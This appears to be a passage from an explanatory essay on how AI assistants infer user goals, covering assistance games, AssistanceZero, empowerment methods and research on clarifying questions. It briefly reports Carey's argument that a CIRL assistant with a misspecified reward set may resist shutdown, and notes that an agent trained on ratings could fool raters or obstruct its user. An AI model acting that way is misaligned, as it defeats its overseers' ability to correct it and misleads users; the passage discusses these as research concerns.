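A habit does more damage than a random mistake, which later feedback will usually outweigh. Suppose the user wants a house but always picks up a bucket first because it is useful in ordinary play. If the agent sees this ten times and treats each as separate evidence with β = 1, its probability that the user wants a waterfall rises from 0.25 to over 0.99, so more data makes it more certain of the wrong task. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers wouldn't fix this, since the user isn't answering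 at random.

People also overlook things when they demonstrate a task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces the single β with a separate value for each feature, which can be close to zero for a feature the person isn't paying attention to. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup might watch its height carefully and forget about the laptop below. A robot with a single β would take the path over the laptop as a sign that the person doesn't mind the risk, whereas a robot with separate values can treat it as no evidence either way. The robot then explains in words what it thinks the person wants, so they can object. This addresses the neglected feature directly, which more demonstrations by the same distracted person might not do.

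Beginners pose a different difficulty because their behaviour changes as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person whose average shortfall from the best choices shrinks towards zero with practice. Without further assumptions, an observer can work out which action the person prefers in each situation but not, in general, how the other actions compare. A beginner's mistakes needn't follow the Boltzmann pattern, in which small mistakes are more common than large ones. Under stronger assumptions closer to the Boltzmann model, the paper obtains guarantees that depend on how often the learner visited each situation.

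This matters when the preferred action isn't available. An agent that has watched a new player may know that the player would choose the waterfall. If the map has no water, the agent has to choose between a pen and a house, and it has learned very little about which one the player would prefer.

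## Acting while the task is still uncertain

A user's words and actions usually leave an agent with several possible tasks and a probability for each, but the user still wants something done. The agent could learn a reward function first and then maximise it, or it could keep learning about the task while it works and plan around what it expects to learn.

### Learning first or learning while acting

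*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a very naive version of learning first that alignment researchers once discussed, in which they would infer a reward function for human values from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise it. The simulated backflip is similar on a smaller scale, since the finished robot just did what its learned reward favoured.

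*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares the two designs, calling learning first "reward learning" and learning while acting "assistance". On the podcast TalkRL, Shah explained the difference using the example of a robot that has to bake Alice a pie. Alice can't be reached at the office, and the robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so an assistance robot can make it, wait for Alice to come home, then ask which filling she wants and add it.

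A reward-learning robot has to finish learning before it starts baking. If it starts now, it has to guess the filling, and with three equally likely options it will be right one time in three. If it waits for Alice, it will get the pie right, but she will also have to wait while it makes the crust.

The assistance robot does the work that is useful for every candidate pie and waits to add the filling, which it can't easily remove. Waiting makes sense only because the robot expects an answer from Alice, and if she were away all week, it might as well guess.

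A reward-learning robot could return to learning after every step, which would recover some of the benefit. But each time it acted, it would still choose as though it would never learn anything more. If the crust were ready and its estimate slightly favored apple, it would put in the apples, even if Alice were ten minutes from home.

The designs also lead robots to ask different questions. Shah imagines a new household robot that asks its owner when they like to have dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. It could learn something about the owner's reward function from every answer. An assistance robot would ask about dinner, but it wouldn't ask about the aliens until they seemed likely to arrive, because the answer wouldn't change anything it planned to do before then.

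An assistance robot can also learn by watching and use what it learns immediately. In Shah's example, a robot loads the dishwasher, notices a person collecting pie ingredients, and fetches the mixing bowl. A reward-learning robot could watch the person bake one entire pie and then help with the next.

Agents can learn some of this behaviour in training. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained agents to act alongside a partner who knew the task and to learn from that partner as they went. The agents learned to ask questions and seek information, and a person working with such an agent did better than a person alone.

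Shah compares what an ideal agent of each kind would do, and he says this doesn't settle how to build one. The comparison also isn't an argument against training with human feedback, since a developer could use comparisons or demonstrations to train either kind of agent.

### The assistance game

An assistance game is a model in which a person and an AI assistant share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. Fern and colleagues introduced it in 2014 as a "hidden-goal" problem, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". As Laidlaw and colleagues define it, the game consists of

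- a set of states S that the world can be in;
- the actions open to the person, A_H, and to the assistant, A_R;
- a rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) for how likely each next state is;
- a set Θ of possible tasks, one of which, θ, is the person's actual task;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive;
- a prior over starting states and tasks;
- a discount factor γ for later rewards.

The two players try to maximise the total they can expect,

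J = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

where R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The person can choose actions with θ in view, but the assistant has to rely on what has happened so far.

The assistant gains nothing by making bad work look good, because its reward depends on the person's actual task and not on their opinion of the work. An agent trained on ratings can gain by doing this whenever it fools the raters.

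The game is hard to solve because each player's best strategy depends on the other's. It becomes simpler if the person follows a fixed policy π_H(a_H | s, θ), which gives the probability of each of their actions in each state for each task. The assistant can then treat the person as part of the environment. If it takes action a_R in state s, the probability of moving to s′ is

P(s′ | s, θ, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R),

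with the sum running over everything the person might do. Only one player is left. The unusual feature is θ, which affects what happens and what it is worth, but which the assistant never sees. Researchers call a problem like this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and had studied such problems long before assistance games.

The assistant keeps a probability for each task and updates it after everything the person does, using the formula for feedback as a choice. A good plan takes into account the current probabilities and how they might change. Asking a question is another action, which takes some time but may improve later actions.

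Treating the person's policy as fixed leaves out teaching, though. Someone who knows the assistant is watching may choose an action because it makes their goal clear, even if another would suit them equally well or slightly better when working alone.

### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Most earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals, often in small grids with tasks such as collecting gemstones. The Minecraft building game of Laidlaw and colleagues has over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Its grid has 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the plan. They can't talk, but each can see what the other builds. Both gain a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point when either does so incorrectly.

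The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. PPO agents easily built houses when they could see the plan, but learned to build almost nothing when they couldn't. This comparison comes close to cleanly separating skill from task identification, since the agents were able to build.

The scoring helps to explain the result. If a block has probability p of being correct, placing it earns

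p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

points on average, so it pays only if p is above one half. Early in training nearly every guess is wrong, and the clearest lesson for the agent is to leave the blocks alone. The signal is also noisy. The shared reward rises and falls with the person's own building, and a block that was a sensible guess can still cost a point. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn from this signal both what the person was building and what to do about it.

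The most successful version of PPO the researchers tried rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training signal for placing correct ones, but it still built just 7.2% of the house. They also warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own work is no longer playing an assistance game. It could learn to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from planning. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. A neural network with a memory of the game so far makes four estimates:

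- which block belongs in each cell of the finished house;
- what the person will do next;
- which assistant actions look promising;
- how many more points the pair can expect.

The planner uses these predictions to simulate the game. It tries an assistant action, draws a likely reply from the person's predicted actions, scores the result by averaging over the predicted houses, and continues from there. After many simulations, it favours the action it explored most.

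Training compares the network's guess about the house directly with the real plan. This probably explains much of the improvement, because the network can learn to recognise houses even from games in which the assistant hardly builds anything, whereas PPO learns very little from such games.

The table gives averages over 1,000 games with a simulated person and houses not in the training set. "Actions" is the number of blocks the person placed or removed.

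| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Predicting the house was not enough by itself. Training the best version of PPO to predict the house as well reduced its share of the building from 7.2% to 2.8%. PPO had no planner to turn the prediction into actions. AssistanceZero's planner seems to matter mainly during training, because the agent did just as well afterwards with the planner switched off and the network acting directly. AssistanceZero also needed memory. In a smaller test, the mistakes of an agent without memory slightly outweighed its correct blocks.

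Some of the assistant's behaviour resembles that of the robot with the pie crust. It watches the person mark out a foundation and then digs the rest. It can do this knowing very little about the house, but it would need to know much more to add decorations. In one game the assistant built the walls too high, and when the person removed a single block, it removed the other blocks at that height.

### Real players and the choice of human model

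An assistant that works well with a simulated person may not help a real one. To choose which simulated person to train with, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models of human behavior with the recordings.

Two of the models were reinforcement-learning agents trained to maximise reward, one of them an approximation of the Boltzmann model. They predicted people's actions badly and built much too fast. After ten minutes, people had completed 80% of the house, while these two models had completed 99% and 100%. Models that only imitated the recordings made the best predictions but built too slowly, and the most accurate of them completed 41%. A combined model, which planned ahead but favoured actions to which the imitation model gave a high probability, completed 75%. Combined models also produced the best assistants, and the reward-maximising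 models produced the worst.

The Boltzmann formula may be good enough for interpreting a choice between a bucket and a fence, but an assistant that used it to predict hundreds of building actions in a row would plan its help for someone much quicker and more efficient than its user.

The researchers trained their final assistant with a combined model and compared it with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict a simulated person's actions from 10,000 games and acted when it was confident, much as code-completion tools do. The other was trained further on recordings of a skilled human helper. The simulated person needed 245 actions to build the house alone. The imitation assistants saved the person only four or five actions, while the final assistant, which used the assistance game, saved about 65 and built 26% of the house.

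Then 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the second imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a skilled human helper, in varying orders and without being told anything about their partners. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitation assistant's 1.7 and the human's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections, clearing a whole group of wrong blocks after they removed one or two.

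That is good evidence that assistance games can produce a useful assistant for real people. The comparison with imitation is weaker evidence, because the recordings of the human helper came from only nine sessions. The researchers did not include a comparison with full training on human ratings, which they judged would be difficult to set up. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and raters would struggle to judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

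The people in this study also had a plan in front of them, so they knew exactly what they wanted, but users often don't. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who chooses repeatedly among options and learns how rewarding each one is only by trying it, while the robot sees the choices but not the rewards. If the robot ignored that the person was still learning, its help was mostly worse than none. It would mistake an early experiment for a settled preference and steer the person back to an option they had tried once and disliked.

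### The cost of planning for two

Fixing the human model also keeps the computation manageable. An exact solution to the whole game has to plan for both players at once, which includes choosing a rule for what the person would do under each possible task. There are 2⁴ = 16 such rules with two actions and four tasks, and 10²⁰ with ten actions and 20 tasks. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this exponential growth by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. Even so, the assistant has to plan over all the beliefs it might come to hold, which is generally too slow while someone waits.

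*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) answers this objection with a class of games where one action by the person is enough to determine the goal. The paper's example also shows how badly ordinary inference can fail.

A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, and two blocks are already standing one on top of the other. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for the low shape, and the person, who wants the low shape, puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape could have started with either block, so they would have done the same half the time. The robot's new probability for the low shape is

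(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33.

The robot still assigns a higher probability to the tall shape, so it completes that shape by putting its block on top. If the person had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, which also makes the tall shape. The person can't get the low shape whatever they do. This is true whenever the robot's starting probability for the low shape is below one third.

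Lazarski and Fisac's robot assumes that the person chooses with the robot's reaction in mind. Someone who wanted the tall shape would start on top, because that can't be mistaken for anything else. So when the person places a block at the side, the robot infers that they want the low shape and adds another block beside it. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy when every goal has its own unmistakable signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

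This is a neat result for small games, but it doesn't remove the difficulty for large ones. If each goal needs its own action, a game can't have more goals than actions, and the Minecraft building game has far more. Lazarski and Fisac leave it to future work to study games in which an action only narrows down the possible goals.

Their robot also depends on the person signalling. Suppose 20% of users want the low shape and 80% the tall one. These are the shares who would get the right shape:

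| Robot | Users who act as if alone | Users who signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 80% | 80% |
| One-round method | 60% | 100% |

The 60% arises because users who want the tall shape and don't think about signalling start at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the low one. With these numbers, the one-round method is better only if more than half of the users signal. Lazarski and Fisac answer this criticism by arguing that even when the human model is inaccurate, their robot responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control. The example supports this, since a user who notices how the robot reacts can get either shape next time. With ordinary inference, a user who wants the low shape can't get it even after working out what is going wrong.

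Repetition can help in another way. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a person and an assistant who play many rounds together. It measures "assistance regret", the reward the pair lose compared with the best joint strategy in hindsight. The assistant sees the reward after every round, which is more feedback than most users would provide. The paper also proves fundamental limits on what the assistant can learn in an adaptive version of the problem.

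### A prior that leaves out the true task

An assistant that is uncertain about its task has a reason to let its user switch it off, because a user who tries to do so probably knows something it doesn't. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey argued that this reason disappears if the designers specify the set of possible rewards incorrectly. If the true reward isn't in the set, the assistant can become confident in a wrong one, and the user's attempt to stop it then provides no information that would change its plan.

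Rohin Shah has responded that arguments of this kind are a problem only when the agent's belief about the reward is wrong. By the time it had nothing more to learn, an agent with a correct belief would know, for example, that people don't like to be killed. That is true, but people want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong, and the agent's belief may be what went wrong. Carey suggests that obeying a shutdown command should depend on much less being right, such as one small module that someone has checked.

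A partial remedy is to give every task some probability. Lazarski and Fisac's robot can build the low shape even if it initially gave that shape a 1% probability, provided the user signals clearly. AssistanceZero predicts a block for each cell separately, so it can represent arrangements no one has built, but all its training goals were houses. A player who wanted a statue would probably spend a lot of time removing walls, and nobody has tested whether the assistant would recognize the player's goal.

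Laidlaw and colleagues propose an assistance game for chatbots in which the actions are messages, the goals come from a large collection of written task descriptions, one language model plays the user, and another judges whether the task is done. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask about unclear requests. Its prior over goals would come from whoever compiled the descriptions, and its model of human behavior would come from the language model playing the user.

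### Helping without working out the goal

An assistant doesn't need a list of goals or a model of how people pursue them if it only tries to make its user more able to do whatever they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues take this approach in *AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment". Empowerment measures how much influence a person's actions have on where they end up. If outcomes don't depend on chance, it is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can reach.

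In their example, a person faces four closed doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. A robot that tries to infer the goal may wrongly decide that the person wants door B and open only that one. The person then has one destination, or log₂ 1 = 0 bits of choice. If the robot opens B and C, the person has two destinations, or 1 bit. The robot has no reason to open A and D as well, because they add no destinations the person can reach.

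Counting outcomes takes a lot of computation, so the method estimates empowerment from how widely the person's possible outcomes would vary after a certain number of steps. It adds this estimate to an ordinary reward for things that matter whatever the goal is, such as not colliding with anyone. The researchers tested it in a grid world and in the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, and ran a user study. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference where the work appeared, noted that it improved performance compared with methods that infer the goal.

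Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, extend the approach to larger environments by learning a representation of which future states the person's actions lead to. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, higher empowerment guarantees the person at least a certain reward, averaged over many possible goals. Because it is an average, the guarantee offers little assurance to a user with one particular goal. It also contains β, which measures how reliably the person chooses well, so the proof relies on a model of the person even though the assistant doesn't use one to infer a goal. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists a later project by the same researchers and a colleague that trains language-model agents to empower people.

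Empowerment works best when the user can finish the job quickly once the obstacles are gone. In the hills with the water buckets, an assistant could cut steps up to the cliff and keep the buckets full, and its user could then make a waterfall or water a field. The assistant would have no reason to pour the water. But in the building game, it would have no reason to prefer the right roof to the wrong one, and the person would have to do most of the work.

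Keeping the user's options open can also work against a user who wants fewer. A finished animal pen closes off some ground the user could walk across before, so an assistant that valued only open routes might leave a gap in the fence. The result also depends on how far ahead the assistant looks and what it counts as a different outcome. If it counts only the places the user can reach, it will miss everything the user could do without moving.

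This caution would help with Alice's diamond necklace. Spending the rent money on the necklace would leave her able to do much less next month, which gives the assistant a reason to hesitate even without any knowledge of rent. But paying the rent would also leave her with less money. To see why she should pay it instead of buying the necklace, the assistant has to look far enough ahead to predict that she could lose her home if she doesn't pay.

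## When a clarifying question is worth asking

One question about the rent might have stopped Alice from buying the necklace. Asking is often the quickest way to identify a task, because a user can rule out most of the possible tasks in a few words. But every question interrupts the user, and answering twenty of them could take as much effort as doing the job. The agent therefore needs a way to find good questions and to tell when even the best one isn't worth asking.

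### What makes a request ambiguous

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, give a formal definition of ambiguity. A request states some requirements. Let H be the set of all solutions that meet them, and H\* the set of solutions the person would accept. The request is ambiguous if

H ⊋ H\*,

which means that H contains everything in H\* and something else besides.

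One of their examples is a programming exercise that asks for a function to remove every element that occurs more than once in a list. Given [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], the function could return [4, 3, 5], keeping one copy of each number, or just [3]. Both results arguably fit the exercise, but its author presumably wanted only one.

Nearly every request is ambiguous under this definition. For example, an agent could follow the instruction "Create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it" and still flood somebody's house. An agent that asked about every ambiguous request would rarely start work, so ambiguity alone isn't enough reason to ask.

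Ambiguity is also different from a model's uncertainty. A difficult sum has one acceptable answer, but a weak model might give a different answer each time because it lacks skill, and asking what the user wants won't help. A model can also show no uncertainty about an ambiguous request. In the list exercise, it might write the same program every time because most similar programs in its training data keep one copy of each number. An agent that asks only when its answers vary will therefore ask some useless questions and miss some useful ones.

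A request can also leave out something the agent needs. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives the example of Janet, who had some eggs and ate one. The question of how many she has now is unambiguous, but nobody can answer it without knowing how many she started with. The paper turns problems like this into a multiple-choice test of which missing fact to ask for. Leading models at the time chose correctly for more than 80% of school maths problems, but for less than 50% of logic and planning puzzles. They sometimes chose the wrong question for a puzzle they could solve once given the missing fact. Those models are now well behind the best, but the result suggests that knowing what to ask is a separate skill from solving the problem.

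When a request leaves something out, an agent can assume whatever most people would want, and training on human preferences encourages this. The user doesn't have to do anything, but the agent will get the task wrong for users who want something unusual. This approach also fails for Janet's eggs, because there is no usual number to assume.

The agent can instead ask the particular user what they want. This can help when their wishes are unusual, but not if they can't answer or if the agent would do the same thing whatever they said.

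### Choosing the question that splits the candidates

Kobalczyk and colleagues suspected that language models are better at writing solutions than at judging questions, perhaps because clarifying questions are fairly rare in the text they learn from. Their method uses the model's solutions to compare its questions:

1. The model writes a varied set of candidate solutions that meet all the requirements so far.
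2. It writes several possible questions.
3. For each question, it works out which answer each candidate would imply.
4. It scores each question by how evenly the answers divide the candidates.
5. It puts the question with the highest score to the user.
6. It adds the user's answer to the requirements and starts again with new candidates.

The score is the expected information gain,

−Σ pₖ × log₂ pₖ,

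where pₖ is the share of candidates that imply answer k. Suppose there are eight candidates. A question that splits them 4–4 gives 1 bit, and always leaves four. A question that splits them 7–1 gives only 0.54 bits. The user's answer might identify the right candidate immediately, but seven times out of eight it rules out just one. With even splits, three questions are enough to find one candidate among eight.

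A question with more possible answers can provide more information. Asking "Which of these eight do you want?" gives 3 bits at once, but the user has to read all eight. Kobalczyk and colleagues recommend questions that have few possible answers but still divide the candidates evenly.

The formula treats all the candidates as equally likely. This ignores the agent's prior, which can change which question is best. Suppose that 90% of users want the first of the eight candidates and the rest are divided equally among the other seven. A question that splits the candidates 4–4 gives only 0.32 bits, because the user is almost certainly in the half that contains the favourite. Asking "Do you want the usual one?" splits them 7–1 but gives 0.47 bits. The researchers ignored the prior deliberately, because a model's own probabilities may be badly biased, and their first experiment supports that choice.

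The experiment was a game of twenty questions about animals, shortened to ten. GPT-4o mini answered questions about one of 15 animals, and another model asked them and then ranked ten guesses. A game scored 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if it wasn't on the list. These are the average scores after ten questions:

| How the model chose its questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
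| Wrote one question and asked it | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Wrote five and picked one by its own judgement | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| Wrote five and picked the most even split | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| As above, but weighted by the model's own probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 |

The even split worked best with both models, and using the model's own probabilities made the results worse. But GPT-4o mini, the more capable of the two, did nearly as well when it relied on its own judgement. Today's models are far stronger than either, so they may gain less from the explicit calculation. It is also unclear whether using the model's probabilities would hurt results outside this game. The researchers chose the 15 animals, including a pangolin and an emperor scorpion, and a prior that favours common animals would do little to help find those.

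In a second experiment, the questions were tests of a program. The model could propose an input and output for the user to confirm or reject, or propose only an input and ask what the output should be. A correct program answered in place of the user. The table shows the percentage of the model's programs that passed a hidden set of tests, before any questions and after four. The first figure in each pair is for questions the model wrote without further selection, and the second is for questions chosen by the most even split.

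| Problems and model | Before | After four yes/no questions | After four open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (simple), GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44–47 | 70.8, 85.6 | 75.9, 85.0 |
| HumanEval (simple), GPT-4o mini | 70–71 | 79.6, 81.5 | 83.5, 83.8 |
| APPS (harder), GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31–33 | 62.4, 71.3 | 69.7, 77.3 |
| APPS (harder), GPT-4o mini | 35–36 | 62.9, 75.3 | 75.1, 87.2 |

These are large gains, but some of them probably didn't come from finding out what the user wants. The system discarded every program that failed a test the user had already answered, which removes buggy programs as well as programs that do the wrong task. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that low initial accuracy doesn't show that a problem is ambiguous, and that examples of correct outputs can help a model even when the request is clear.

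They also leave open how an agent should recognise that it needs to ask, and when it should stop. Their formula subtracts a cost from the information gain of each question, but they set the same cost for every question, so it never affects which one the agent chooses. Setting the cost properly would be awkward anyway, because it would mean converting a user's time into bits, the unit of information gain.

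### When the answer is worth having

An agent can decide whether to ask a clarifying question by comparing how much the answer would improve the result with the value of the user's time. Suppose a user tells an agent to send a document to Sam, and their contacts include two Sams. The agent thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the user means a colleague and a 0.3 probability that they mean a customer. Sending the document to the right Sam is worth 10, and answering the question takes user time worth 1, so asking first is worth 9. If the document contains everyone's salaries, sending it to the wrong Sam is worth −20. Sending it to the colleague without asking is then worth 1 on average, so the agent should ask. If the document is a leaflet that either Sam would happily pass on, sending it to the wrong one is still worth 8. Sending it to the colleague without asking is then worth 9.4 on average,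 so the agent should send it without asking.

| | Salaries | Leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Send it to the colleague at once | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 |
| Ask first | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The agent should ask which Sam is meant before sending the salaries, but send the leaflet without asking. One question would remove all 0.88 bits of uncertainty in either case, so the information gain is the same, but the value of the information differs. Before subtracting the penalty for asking, this value is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the resulting loss, which is 0.3 × 30 = 9 for the salaries and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the leaflet. With these probabilities, asking is worthwhile whenever sending the document to the wrong Sam has a value below about 6.7.

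A fixed confidence threshold can't get both cases right. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 80% sure would ask about the leaflet, and one with a threshold of 60% would send the salaries without asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise such thresholds because developers have to tune them for each task. They propose that the agent weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it, using one method for everything from casual games to medical diagnosis.

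Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the general formula. If U(y) is how much the user values the result y, a question is worth

E[ max over y of E[U(y) | answer] ] − max over y of E[U(y)].

To calculate the first term, the agent finds the best result to aim for after each possible answer, then averages over the answers. The second term is the best it can expect without asking. If every answer would lead to the same result, the two terms are equal and the question is worth nothing. An agent asked for a picture of a family having breakfast could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably worth more.

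The most informative question can be worth nothing to an agent if the answer doesn't help it choose. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about them but wouldn't help the agent choose a flight, while asking when they need to arrive would. In a numerical version, the agent has to guess a coin flip and can ask about either the coin or an unrelated number from 1 to 8. Asking about the number gives 3 bits of information but leaves the agent's chance of guessing correctly at 50%, while asking about the coin gives 1 bit and raises that chance to 100%.

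The formula assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of the answer. Real agents may not, so Huang and colleagues compare how well a given agent does after asking with how well it does without asking. In one conversation collected for training, a traveller answered that they wanted "the same airline logo on every plane." The untrained model copied this answer into a search, which failed. After training, the model correctly treated the answer as a request for a single airline and chose a suitable trip.

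### Training agents to ask

An agent can't calculate the value of a clarifying question because it doesn't know how much each missing detail matters to the user. It has to learn to predict this from many thousands of conversations, far more than people would sit through, so researchers train agents with simulated users.

Pranav M R and colleagues started from detailed descriptions of photographs. One language model split each description into details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and wrote the rest as a short request. In one case, the request mentioned a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole, and the hidden details included the black horse and buggy on the sign, the direction they faced and the blue sky behind it. The model in training, Qwen3-8B, then asked questions. A simulated user with access to the full description answered them but was told not to volunteer anything. Qwen then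 wrote its own description of the picture, and its reward was the share of the hidden details that another model found in it.

Qwen made 32 attempts at each request, and training favoured the attempts that recovered more details than average. Most attempts recovered the details that were easy to guess from the request, so those details earned little credit and training mainly rewarded asking good questions.

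On new requests, with one question allowed per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so training hadn't made the model better at guessing. Part of the improvement came from broader questions, since 31% of the answers to the trained model's questions contained two or more hidden details.

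The researchers then ran a study with 76 people and 456 rounds. It was preregistered, meaning they published their plan before collecting the data. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a picture like it, and answered as many of the agent's questions as they liked, up to 15. An image generator then drew a picture from the agent's final description. Each person did three rounds with the trained model and three with the untrained one. The researchers measured fidelity by how much closer the conversation brought the picture, and the description behind it, to the original, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical items.

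| Average per round | Untrained | Trained | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity, picture | 0.0085 | 0.0160 | +0.014 (0.005 to 0.024) |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 | +0.034 (0.016 to 0.052) |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 | −2.27 (−2.82 to −1.72) |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds | – |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 | – |

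The adjusted similarity differences compare conversations that are about the same photograph and have the same number of answers. The trained model also had a clear advantage without this adjustment.

This is good evidence that training with simulated users can improve an agent's questions to real people. The trained model roughly doubled the gain in similarity while asking about two fewer questions and taking 18% less time. But its questions were about 21 words longer and people wrote longer answers, so they did more reading and writing overall. The gains are also small on the similarity scale, and the scores don't measure whether people were happier with their pictures. The trained model was compared only with the same small model before training, so a larger model might have asked equally good questions without any training.

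The study with people didn't test whether the agent could tell when to stop asking questions, because it kept asking until the participant wanted no more. When Pranav M R and colleagues let the trained models decide when to stop questioning simulated users, the models tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a questioner, CLARITI, for software repair, where bug reports often leave out something the programmer needs. They removed information from real bug reports and had a questioner ask all its questions at once. A simulated user answered from the full report, and a separate coding agent then attempted the repair.

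| Questioner | Repairs that passed all tests | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, with the full report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI recovered three quarters of the performance lost to the missing information. On 250 bug reports, it made three more repairs than GPT-5, so the two performed about equally well, but CLARITI, which has 8 billion parameters, asked 41% fewer questions.

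Running the coding agent after every set of questions would have made training too slow, so the researchers first worked out what makes a good question. They compared 700 incomplete reports and found that success depended most on details of the error, such as the message the program printed. CLARITI's reward favoured questions that asked for information that matters for the repair, were specific to the report, hadn't already been answered in it, and could be answered by the user. About 26% of CLARITI's questions were about the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

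Without the reward for questions the user could answer, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent's work by filling its instructions with useless text. This explanation doesn't fit the other results very well. The share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%. GPT-5 nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, still reached 29.6% success with a similar share, 33.9%, so something else about the questions must have changed as well.

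Huang and colleagues' method, CLEAT, trains an agent directly on the value of its questions. During training, the system pauses a conversation and tries different continuations with the same simulated user. The agent carries on alone in two continuations, asks one question in two more, and usually tries a second question in another. The difference in average results between asking a question and carrying on alone is an estimate of what that question is worth to the agent at that point. A small network learns to predict these values, and later prompts the agent to ask only if the best available question has a predicted value above zero. The system keeps making new comparisons throughout training because the value of asking rises as the agent gets better at using answers and falls as it gets better at working alone.

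They also tried selecting training questions by information gain, but selecting by value gave better average results in all six settings they compared. In customer service for an airline and a telecoms company, selecting by information gain was worse than using no guidance, by 3.3 and 2.0 points. One possible reason they give is that informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the job. Each result averages only three runs, which varied by a few points, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison.

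Huang and colleagues also tested how well agents judge when to ask. On IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague and clear instructions, their trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones. An agent that asked about every instruction would score 100% on that measure, so they also measured how often an agent was right about whether to ask, counting clear instructions too. Their agent was right 84.0% of the time, the best of the methods they tested. Methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in how often they were right.

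An agent can also be right to ask but ask the wrong thing. The same agent recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance, compared with 54.3% for the untrained model. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the results of whole conversations recovered 53.7%, so rewarding good results doesn't necessarily teach an agent what to ask.

One problem in another benchmark asks for a number with a certain property modulo a second number, which the researchers had deleted. CLEAT's agent asked for the missing number, was told it was 23, and solved the problem. Two agents trained by other methods assumed a number and worked on the wrong problem.

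### People who can't answer, tire or haven't decided

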